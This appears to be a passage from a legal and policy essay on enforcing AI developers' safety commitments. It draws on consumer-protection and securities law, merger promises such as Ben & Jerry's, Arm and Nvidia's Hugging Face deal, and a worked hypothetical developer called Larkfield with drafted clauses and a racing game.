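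The Gateway case suggests another argument. Suppose a hospital signed a three-year contract with a developer because the developer had promised to pause, and the developer withdrew the promise after one year. The hospital could say that the developer had changed the terms after taking its money. But the Commission would struggle to show that this injured the hospital in particular, because the hospital would still get the service it paid for, and any extra danger from the next model would fall on everyone. Gateway's customers, by contrast, had given the company personal data, which it then used against their wishes.

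#### The White House accord

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the voluntary accord of September 2026 may be more enforceable than it looks because the companies made their commitments in public, so the Commission could punish a company that broke them. The article describes this as a flexible kind of regulation, in which companies choose their own auditors and the government steps in only if they break their word.

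The wording is a serious obstacle, because the signatories said only what they believe each company "should" do. The Commission would have a better case against a company that later falsely claimed to have the accord's controls in place. Even then, the company could argue that a word like "robust" is puffery. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect the company from a lawsuit.

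The Commission would also have to connect the statement to a purchase. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed a document at the White House. The connection would be stronger if the company repeated the pledge on its sales pages, or if a bank required its suppliers to follow the accord.

The Commission would also have to be willing to act. The president would be accusing companies of breaking an accord he invited them to sign, and earlier that month he had called warnings about AI a "HOAX", according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Cato Institute worries instead that officials could be harsh with a company they dislike, because nobody has defined what the government may do to a company that breaks the accord. It cites the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. In that dispute,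 a district court found that the government had retaliated against the company, though an appeals panel later upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### The 2026 inquiry and the state lawsuits

The day after the leaders signed the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC did not say whether it had found any violation.

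In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the Commission wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and planned to question senior executives. Investigators may be comparing what the companies said about safety with what they did. Andrew Ferguson, the Commission's chairman, also sits on a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's view, seems more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulating it.

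Most states have their own laws against deceiving consumers, and the attorney general can usually sue without proving that any particular customer relied on the deception. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe while hiding its dangers. Florida alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating the safety of GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted longer, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If Florida can prove this, it could use the rushed test to show that a public assurance of safety was misleading. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

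Eight more states sued on 14 October. Arizona's Attorney General, Kris Mayes, alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT "puts safety first", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that her complaint also argues that OpenAI has drifted from its original public-interest mission. Of these cases, hers comes closest to treating a founding commitment as a consumer promise. OpenAI could answer that "safety first" is puffery, so Arizona will probably need to point to more specific claims, such as the assurances OpenAI gave parents.

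OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. Those claims are mostly about what ChatGPT says to children and vulnerable people, so a victory for the states would not establish that a safety framework is a promise to consumers.

The suits could still matter to developers because of the money at stake. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation (Stan 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $1 billion, while the maximum for breaking a framework under California's SB 53 is $1 million. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

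Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would resemble the promises to pause that developers have declined to make or have withdrawn. A judge may refuse it, because it goes far beyond correcting a misleading claim about a chatbot.

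### When a false safety statement is securities fraud

Securities law separately protects investors. Suppose Larkfield is a listed company and its chief executive tells investors in March that every system holding its weights meets Security Level 4, although she has a report on her desk saying two of them don't. In June thieves use one of those two systems to steal the weights, the report becomes public, and the share price falls from $50 to $35. A shareholder who bought in April would have to prove five things to recover the loss.

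| Element | What it means | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statement | The company said something untrue, or told a half-truth | Two systems were below Level 4 |
| Materiality | A reasonable investor would probably think it important | The weights are Larkfield's most valuable asset |
| Intent | The speaker knew it was false or was reckless about it | She had the report |
| Reliance | The investor relied on the statement | Courts presume this if the shares trade in an efficient market, because the price reflects public statements |
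| Loss | The truth coming out caused the investor to lose money | Part of the $15 fall |

In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue for fraud under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission unless it made one of the company's statements misleading. If Larkfield's chief executive had never mentioned security levels, this shareholder would have had a much weaker case.

The loss requirement creates another gap. Suppose Larkfield openly breaks its promise and trains a better model, and its shares rise by 10 per cent. Its shareholders have lost nothing, so they have no claim. Investors are likely to sue only when a broken promise loses them money.

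### BP, Massey and Cigna

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which had hired the rig, had told investors about a new safety management system for its operations. Shareholders said BP had not made clear that the system excluded rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas let some of their claims about BP's safety statements go ahead, because a specific description of what a system covers can be false.

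But the investors who had bought before the explosion could not sue as a group. An appeals court agreed in 2015 that their method of calculating damages assumed that none of them would have bought BP shares had they known the truth, which might have been the case for only some of them. BP's $175 million settlement the following year went to people who had bought after the explosion, while BP was understating the size of the spill. The safety statements were specific enough to support a lawsuit, but investors had difficulty using them to win compensation.

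Shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company, did better. An explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people that same month. Massey had said that safety came first and had published accident rates better than the industry average. Shareholders alleged that it had left out many accidents and knew about serious violations at the mine. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and the shareholders later received a $265 million settlement. The settlement did not establish that Massey lied, but the accident rates gave shareholders something they could check against the company's records.

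The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the law, and its code of ethics stressed the importance of compliance. In 2016 the government barred it from signing up new customers for some Medicare plans because of serious failures. Shareholders sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) a federal appeals court called the code's statements "a textbook example of 'puffery'". The court thought no reasonable investor would take such general language as an assurance that the company was fully complying.

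Most safety language from AI developers is closer to Cigna's than to Massey's. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus refers to "our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", which a court would probably treat as puffery. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain more statements that investors could test, such as descriptions of safeguards already in use.

### The SEC's cases

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can also sue over misleading statements, and it doesn't have to prove that any investor relied on them or lost money. It has brought several cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in its AI predictions. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto, a listed company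 that sold order-taking software to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about how much human help the software needed. Three months later, it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were completing by hand.

Like the FTC's cases, these concerned what a product could do. The best precedent for a safety statement is the SEC's case against Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already found that part of the plane's flight-control software posed a safety problem, and Boeing was redesigning it. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them. An AI developer that publicly called a model safe while its own staff were documenting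 a serious flaw could face a similar case.

### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Fraud law already covered its private share sales, but listing added a stricter kind of liability for the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus.

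If that document contained a false statement about something material, or left out something needed to keep it from misleading, investors who bought shares in the offering can sue. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them, and they usually don't have to prove that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

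This liability is large but has limits. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If the discovery of a false statement cut the price to $73, the buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion. But the law covers only losses below the offer price. Someone who bought at $111.50 on the first day would lose $21.50 a share if the price fell to $90, and could recover none of it this way.

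Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic let employees sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. People who bought on the exchange may therefore be unable to tell whether their shares came from the offering or from employees.

#### Plans and forecasts

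Since 1995, American law has protected listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts and plans if they attach meaningful warnings. The standard warning paragraph that undermined Moderna's patent pledge comes from this law. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the protection, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the plans in its prospectus. Anthropic could still rely on an older principle, under which judges consider specific warnings printed alongside a forecast.

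The protection is available for later statements. When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay its next model, the length of the delay was a plan, so an investor who sued over it might have to prove that Amodei knew the stated length was false. The protection doesn't cover his description of the company's existing security, because that was a statement of fact.

#### Ninety-three pages of warnings

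Companies reduce their legal exposure by warning investors about what might go wrong. Anthropic's warnings take up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. TheZvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

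After these warnings, an investor would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had promised to be safe or to slow down alone. Anthropic also calls its scaling policy a "voluntary framework", which reminds readers that it can change the policy. A company that openly reserves the right to revise a promise faces little risk under securities law when it does so.

A risk warning to investors can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million because it had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. Anthropic therefore had a reason to be frank in its share filings about its earlier model delay and about meeting its threshold for automated research. The public may have learned these two important facts about safety because of securities law, although the law's purpose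 is to inform investors.

Securities law exists to protect investors, which limits its usefulness for enforcing promises to the public. *The State of AI*, a commentary site, points out that rules on risk factors are based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, wants companies to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. A company's caution can also lead to a lawsuit from investors if the company hid how much that caution would cost them.

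### Which wording exposes Larkfield?

Larkfield's lawyers could compare several ways of describing its security.

| Wording | When it could support a claim |
|---|---|
| "We are committed to the highest standards of security" | Almost never, because it is puffery |
| "We intend to secure our models before scaling" | If managers had no such intention when they wrote it |
| "Larkfield will not start a run of more than 10²⁷ operations until Tidewell has confirmed that its systems meet Level 4" | If managers already planned to break it, or kept advertising it after they had |
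| "Every system that holds our weights meets Level 4" | If one of them doesn't, and customers or investors would care |
| "Larkfield has never started such a run without Tidewell's confirmation" | If it has, and customers or investors would care |

Larkfield's actual commitment is in the middle. It is strong as a contract because the Halden Centre can enforce it, but weaker under deception law because a promise about what Larkfield will do is harder to prove false than a statement about what it has already done.

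### Do companies promise less when they can be sued?

A lawyer who saw this table might tell Larkfield to use the vaguest sentence, or say nothing. Something like this may have happened with corporate climate targets. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed companies with targets for cutting emissions and found that about a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. One likely reason is fear of being accused of greenwashing, or exaggerating environmental virtues, although the survey can't show how much that fear mattered. Similarly, privacy policies became long and full of exceptions after the FTC began to enforce them.

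This effect is harder to show among AI developers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nine months before it went public, but it gave other reasons. The White House accord's weak wording may reflect what the companies were willing to do rather than concern about legal liability.

Liability also makes the remaining promises more credible. A developer that says every system meets Level 4 has something to lose if it is lying. The law supplies this penalty, so the developer doesn't have to create one. Companies that expect their claims to be true risk little beyond weak lawsuits. Those that aren't sure have a good reason to keep quiet, so customers can learn something from their silence.

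Lawmakers can make it harder for companies to say nothing. California has required commercial websites that collect personal data to post a privacy policy since 2004, much as SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. But a company can satisfy either law with a document that promises little.

### Larkfield's certification clause

The founders decide to turn their promise into a regular statement of fact, as the Commission did with Zuckerberg's quarterly certificates. They add this to the agreement with the Ostler Foundation:

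> Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, Larkfield's chief executive will sign and publish a statement listing every training run in that quarter that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and whether each complied with Schedule A. Larkfield will give the statement to its customers and, if it sells shares to the public, include it in its reports to investors. It will correct any error within five days of finding it. Larkfield will not call the commitment an aspiration, and whenever it advertises the commitment, it will say how the commitment can be changed.

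Suppose Larkfield starts a forbidden run in August. By 15 October the chief executive must admit it, sign a false statement or miss the deadline. If she signs a false statement, the FTC, a state attorney general and perhaps Larkfield's investors could all have a case and would not need Ostler's permission to bring it. If she publishes nothing, anyone can see that the statement is late.

The final sentence is a compromise. Larkfield's lawyers wanted to add that the company may change its policy at any time, but that would be untrue because Ostler has a veto. Describing the real procedure for changes protects Larkfield from claims that it hid its freedom to change the commitment, without making the commitment sound weaker than it is.

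The clause works less well if managers hide the run from the chief executive. The FTC could still act on her false statement because it doesn't have to prove intent. But investors suing for fraud would have to show that someone whose knowledge counts as the company's knew the truth or was reckless, and Larkfield would argue that its chief executive was deceived too.

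## Promises made when a company is bought

Anyone who bought Larkfield could appoint the chief executive who signs its quarterly statements, cut the security team's budget, and train models in another company that has made no such commitments. Founders who sell can ask the buyer for a mission-protection agreement, which is a set of sale terms that oblige the buyer to preserve the company's purpose or independence. Founders in other industries have tried this for decades, with mixed results.

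### What Ben & Jerry's asked for

The consumer goods company Unilever bought the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, in a deal that Unilever (2000) valued at $326 million. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had used the company to promote social causes, and told reporters they would have preferred to keep it independent, according to FoodOnline (2000). *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) treats the widespread belief that corporate law forced the directors to accept the offer as a legend.

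The directors obtained unusually detailed terms. Cohen later filed the merger agreement in court as an exhibit to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

| Kind of term | What Unilever accepted | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board | Existing directors and their chosen successors fill seven of 11 seats, and an outside company fills two. Unilever can remove these directors only at the request of their own group | Unilever appoints the chief executive, after consulting the founders or other directors |
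| Reserved decisions | The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand. It can block new products, marketing and uses of the trademark that would harm the brand | Unilever controls finance and operations, and has the last word on the yearly business plan |
| Spending floor | At least $1.1 million a year for charity, rising with prices and sales | After ten years, Unilever can stop if the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work is no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it |
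| Jobs and location | No large job cuts for two years, and substantial operations in Vermont for five | Both expire |
| Reporting | An outside adviser audits Unilever's own social performance every year | Unilever has to agree to the targets |

Terms like these weaken once the sale closes. Until then, the sellers can walk away, so the buyer has a reason to be generous. Once the buyer has paid, most sellers have no financial reason to care what happens next, and the buyer chooses the managers and sets the budget of the company it promised to leave alone. This is another case of the time consistency problem.

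The right to sue matters more after a sale closes, and the Ben & Jerry's agreement gave a weaker right than it appeared to. Under the contract, two directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, could sue Unilever only over staff benefits, jobs, pay policy, the Vermont operations and a $5 million fund for small suppliers. They had to act together, and the contract named no successors. FoodOnline described the right more broadly, reporting that the two directors could sue at Unilever's expense to guarantee the social mission.

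Under Unilever's merger agreement with Ben & Jerry's, individual directors could sue over appointments and removals, and the foundation could sue over a single $5 million gift. But no outsider could sue to defend the board's powers over the mission and the brand. Only the parties to the agreement could do so, and in practice that meant Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever now owned.

### Five years of dispute

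In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Unilever got around this in June 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli rights to the local licensee, who wanted to keep selling in the territories. A week later, Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever in the company's name, arguing that Unilever could not sell the trademark without the board's approval.

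Under the 2000 merger agreement, the parties accepted that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle them to an injunction. But in August 2022 Judge Andrew Carter, in New York, refused to grant one because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. A judge may still require evidence that money would not be an adequate remedy, even if the contract states this.

The two sides settled that December, and the sale stood. They kept the terms confidential, but Ben & Jerry's disclosed some when it sued again in November 2024. Unilever had agreed to respect the board's responsibility for the social mission and to provide $5 million for human rights groups chosen by Ben & Jerry's. In the new suit, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of stopping it from speaking in support of Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza, and of threatening to dismantle the board.

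Greenfield resigned in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the merger agreement had protected the company's mission and values "in perpetuity", but that the company had lost the independence this gave it.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9 per cent stake. Under Magnum, the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board lost her seat. Directors allege that removing them violated the merger agreement, according to Moneywise. Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports Magnum's reply that its changes were "wholly aligned" with the agreement.

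The parties also disagree about money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which won the right to join the lawsuit in March 2026, says Magnum stopped funding it. Magnum says it is committed to funding the foundation. The ten years of guaranteed funding ended long ago, so a judge may have to decide whether the foundation's work is still "reasonably acceptable" to the company that pays for it. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) also alleges that Unilever froze the independent directors' pay after the Israeli sale. This is one side's account, but the merger agreement's terms on the board don't guarantee the directors any pay.

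On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of Ben & Jerry's suit against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He rejected seven of the ten claims entirely and an eighth in part, according to RetailDetail's *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry's tegen Unilever*. The two claims that survived in full concern overdue payments, one to Ben & Jerry's and one to Palestinian almond farmers. The case continues, with Magnum now the defendant.

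In five years the independent board has not won a court order protecting the mission, and the claims that have held up best are about money.

Cohen now wants to buy the brand back, but Magnum says it is not for sale. In 2000 the founders could have asked for the right to buy the company back at a price set by a formula if Unilever overrode the board. Unilever might have refused or offered less for the shares.

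### Cadbury's factory and Arm's engineers

The Takeover Panel, the public body that regulates bids for British listed companies, can hold a buyer to some of its promises. It learned to do this partly from a failure.

In 2009 the American food company Kraft bid for the chocolate maker Cadbury. Cadbury had planned to close its Somerdale factory near Bristol and move the work to Poland, but Kraft said it believed it could keep Somerdale open. Kraft won control in early February 2010. A week later it announced that the factory would close after all, with the loss of about 400 jobs.

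The Panel publicly criticised Kraft that May. It accepted that Kraft had sincerely believed what it said, but found that the belief had no reasonable basis because Kraft didn't know how far Cadbury had got with the move to Poland. The Panel did not fine Kraft, and the factory stayed closed.

In 2011 the Panel began to require bidders to keep to their stated plans for a year unless circumstances changed materially. In 2014 the drug maker Pfizer tested the limits of this approach when it bid for AstraZeneca. It promised to keep a fifth of its research staff in Britain for five years, but reserved the right to change this if circumstances changed significantly. The bid failed, and in January 2015 the Panel divided bidders' promises into two kinds:

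- A post-offer intention statement describes what the bidder plans to do. It must be accurate and have a reasonable basis, but the bidder may change its plans.
- A post-offer undertaking binds the bidder. It must be precise, have a time limit and allow objective checking. The bidder must list any exceptions in advance, and they cannot depend on its own judgement. The Panel can require an independent supervisor to monitor the bidder, and can ask a court to enforce the undertaking.

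The Japanese investment company SoftBank gave one of the first undertakings in 2016, when it bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion. It promised that within five years it would at least double Arm's British workforce of about 1,750, employ more people abroad, and keep the headquarters in Cambridge. By the deadline in September 2021, Arm had about 3,500 staff in Britain.

Six months later, after SoftBank failed to sell Arm to the chip maker Nvidia, Arm said it would cut up to 15 per cent of its staff worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States. SoftBank had kept its promise, and nothing prevented the cuts once it expired. The promise may also have been fairly easy to keep, because Arm was already growing.

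### WhatsApp's assurances

In February 2014, when Facebook announced that it was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum told users that nothing would change for them. In April the Federal Trade Commission warned both companies that WhatsApp's existing privacy promises would still apply after the sale.

Facebook also needed the deal approved by the European Commission, which reviews large mergers. It told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information.

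The fine was less than two days of Facebook's revenue, and it did not undo the merger or stop the companies from sharing data. The Commission fined Facebook for misleading the Commission, not for breaking Koum's promise to users. A buyer that had given the regulator an honest but vague answer would not have been fined.

According to Brian Acton, WhatsApp's other co-founder, his contract gave him all his remaining shares at once if Facebook began "implementing" ways to make money from WhatsApp without the founders' consent. When he invoked the clause, Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring such ideas. Acton left in 2017 and gave up shares worth about $850 million rather than fight Facebook's interpretation.

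### When the buyer still owes the sellers money

Sellers have a reason to keep watching the buyer if part of the price depends on what happens after the sale. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion. It agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain regulatory and sales milestones, and to work as hard towards those milestones as it did on its own priority devices.

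Instead, Johnson & Johnson made one of Auris's robots compete with a robot from its own project, then combined the two programmes, which set the work back. Auris's former shareholders sued in Delaware through a representative. In September 2024 the Court of Chancery awarded them more than $1 billion. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling but sent the damages back for recalculation, because the lower court had read into the contract a duty that the parties had not written.

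The promise to work "as hard as for its own priority devices" set no number, but a judge could compare it with the company's records. The former shareholders also had a billion dollars at stake, which made a long lawsuit worth paying for. A similar arrangement could work for a safety promise if the buyer owed the sellers extra money for breaking it. However, the sellers might then hope for a breach, like the holder of a hostage in Williamson's example.

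### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014. DeepMind's founders said that Google had agreed not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that a separate agreement would give this board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never published the agreement or the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping its promises.

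DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give the laboratory more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google had a lot of leverage because it covered DeepMind's large losses, and in 2019 it waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, two years before it dropped its pledge on weapons. The founders may have had a strong agreement in 2014, but they depended on Google's money and could not strengthen the agreement without its consent.

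### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's shareholders, and up to $1 billion in shares will go to employees who stay.

Nvidia has a motive to favour its own chips on Hugging Face. But Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in the company blog post *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's computing power to build on it.

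Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the deal, counts four promises. Nvidia put three of them in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission:

- The platform will stay open.
- Users will be able to upload and download the models they choose.
- The platform will support other companies' chips.

The fourth promise, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power, appears in Huang's blog post and on his personal social media account. Since it is the most specific, it would have been the most useful one to file.

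The filing makes the promises easier for investors to cite in a lawsuit, but it does not make them a contract with Hugging Face's users. Nvidia's public statements set no duration for the promises, no test of whether they are kept, and no outside enforcer. The company could keep every promise and still make models run better on its own chips, because it could support rivals' chips less well. According to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, Nvidia also warned in the filing that government restrictions might harm the platform. That is a sensible warning to investors, but Nvidia could also use it to explain removing some open models later.

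Huang resigned in November, before the deal closed. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that Kress, the finance chief, is running the company until the board finds a successor. The board's new chair said he expected customer commitments to continue, but the filing and the press release about the resignation did not mention Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, promised to keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Once the deal closes, he will head an Nvidia subsidiary.

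Users' best hope of an enforceable promise may be the US Department of Justice, which has reportedly been asking how the purchase would affect competition (Tom's Hardware, *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*). The department could ask Nvidia to accept a court order as a condition of the deal, and a judge could then punish Nvidia for breaking it, even if Huang has left by then. The order could adopt Inside the Suits' suggested test of whether, a year after closing, users can upload, download and run a model built for AMD's or Intel's chips on an equal footing.

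Regulators have doubted Nvidia's promises of openness before. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm in 2020, it promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone, including Nvidia's competitors. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal anyway in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reports that Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, which leaves time to improve the terms.

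### Which promises held

| Promise | Form | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's social mission | Merger agreement | The company Unilever had bought | No court order protecting the mission |
| Cadbury's factory | Statement of belief | Takeover Panel | Criticism; the factory closed |
| Arm's jobs | Binding undertaking | Takeover Panel, through a court | Kept until it expired |
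| WhatsApp's data | Statements to users and regulators | European Commission, for misleading it | A fine; the data sharing went ahead |
| Auris's milestones | Contract | Former shareholders | Award of more than $1 billion, then partly reversed |
| DeepMind's autonomy | Unpublished agreement | Unknown | Google ended the talks |
| Hugging Face's openness | Blog post and regulatory filing | Perhaps regulators or investors | Too early to tell |

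Arm's and Auris's terms worked best. A third party could check them against records, by counting employees at Arm and comparing Auris with other product lines. Someone outside the buyer's control also had a reason to act, which was public duty in Arm's case and money in Auris's. In contrast, Ben & Jerry's board had to argue about the meaning of a social mission with a parent company that could influence who sat on the board and what they were paid.

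These are only a few well-known cases, and broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. Unilever also tolerated Ben & Jerry's activism for about 20 years, which it might not have done without the agreement. But the agreement did not hold when the two sides seriously disagreed, and a safety promise would also have to hold in a serious disagreement.

Measurable terms also have a drawback. SoftBank promised a specific number of jobs, and Arm was free to cut them as soon as the promise expired. A promise to stay true to a mission is much harder to put in measurable terms, so founders may end up protecting what is easy to count.

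### Larkfield's change-of-control clause

Larkfield's promise is already measurable, and the Ostler Foundation can veto a merger that would weaken it. But a buyer could simply buy the founders' 60 per cent of the votes without a merger. It could then leave Larkfield's commitment untouched and train a larger model in one of its own companies, using Larkfield's staff and code. The founders therefore sign a further promise to Ostler, along with Larkfield:

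> The founders will not sell control of Larkfield, and Larkfield will not merge or transfer its models, training code or most of its chips, until the buyer signs this agreement. The buyer must accept Schedule A for every training run by any company in its group. Before the sale closes, it must raise the sum at Merrow to at least 10 per cent of the purchase price and deposit enough to pay for five years of Pellworth's monitoring and both charities' legal costs. These terms do not expire and bind any later buyer. Weakening them counts as weakening Schedule A.

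Suppose a cloud company offers $60 billion for Larkfield when Merrow is holding $4 billion. Before it gets the shares, the cloud company must add $2 billion, pay the monitor and accept the security rule for its own laboratory. If it refuses, Ostler can ask the arbitrator to stop the founders from selling. Once the sale has closed, the cloud company can't withhold the charities' money, because Merrow already has it.

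The clause will put off some buyers, especially those with their own frontier laboratories, and others will pay less. The founders would bear most of that cost, which makes the promise more believable but also gives them a reason to seek Ostler's consent to a weaker version when a good offer comes. Larkfield might also need a rescue and find that nobody will accept the terms.

Bankruptcy is the largest gap. An American bankruptcy court can often sell a failed company's assets free of claims against them, so a buyer might get the weights and chips without agreeing to keep the company's promises. The money at Merrow might survive if the lawyers had shielded it well enough from creditors, but a company that has just bought Larkfield's weights cheaply may not care what happens to that money.

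## Whether a self-imposed commitment can hold while rivals race

The terms of a sale bind anyone who buys Larkfield, but not its competitors. If a rival starts a bigger training run on badly protected computers, Larkfield must keep waiting for Tidewell while the rival wins its customers. Many people doubt that any company would wait for long.

### The sceptical argument

The doubters reason in four steps:

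1. Restraint costs a company its lead. While it waits, rivals release better models and attract its customers, researchers and investors.
2. The danger depends on the least careful developer. If one company sells a model that helps terrorists, it hardly matters that the others held theirs back.
3. A company that waits alone therefore pays a price without making anyone safer, so a sensible company will stop waiting, even if it cares about safety.
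4. Everyone can see this in advance, so nobody relies on the promise in the first place.

Anthropic relied on the first two steps when it withdrew its promise to pause.

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose Larkfield has one rival, Corvane, and the next generation of models will earn $100 billion in profit. Each company can either wait until its weights are secure or race. If they make the same choice, they split the profit. If only one waits, it gets $20 billion and the other gets $80 billion. But if either company races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, after which governments shut down the industry and neither earns anything.

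| Average profit, in billions of dollars | Corvane waits | Corvane races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield waits | Larkfield 50, Corvane 50 | Larkfield 16, Corvane 64 |
| Larkfield races | Larkfield 64, Corvane 16 | Larkfield 40, Corvane 40 |

Larkfield earns more by racing whether Corvane waits (64 instead of 50) or races (40 instead of 16). Corvane faces the same choice, so both race and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. If Larkfield promises to wait, Corvane has no reason to believe it. Even if Larkfield keeps its promise, Corvane races and the risk of disaster is still 20 per cent.

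### Changing the game

The result depends on the assumptions that the companies can't react to each other, nobody punishes a broken promise, neither company is ahead, and one reckless company is as dangerous as two.

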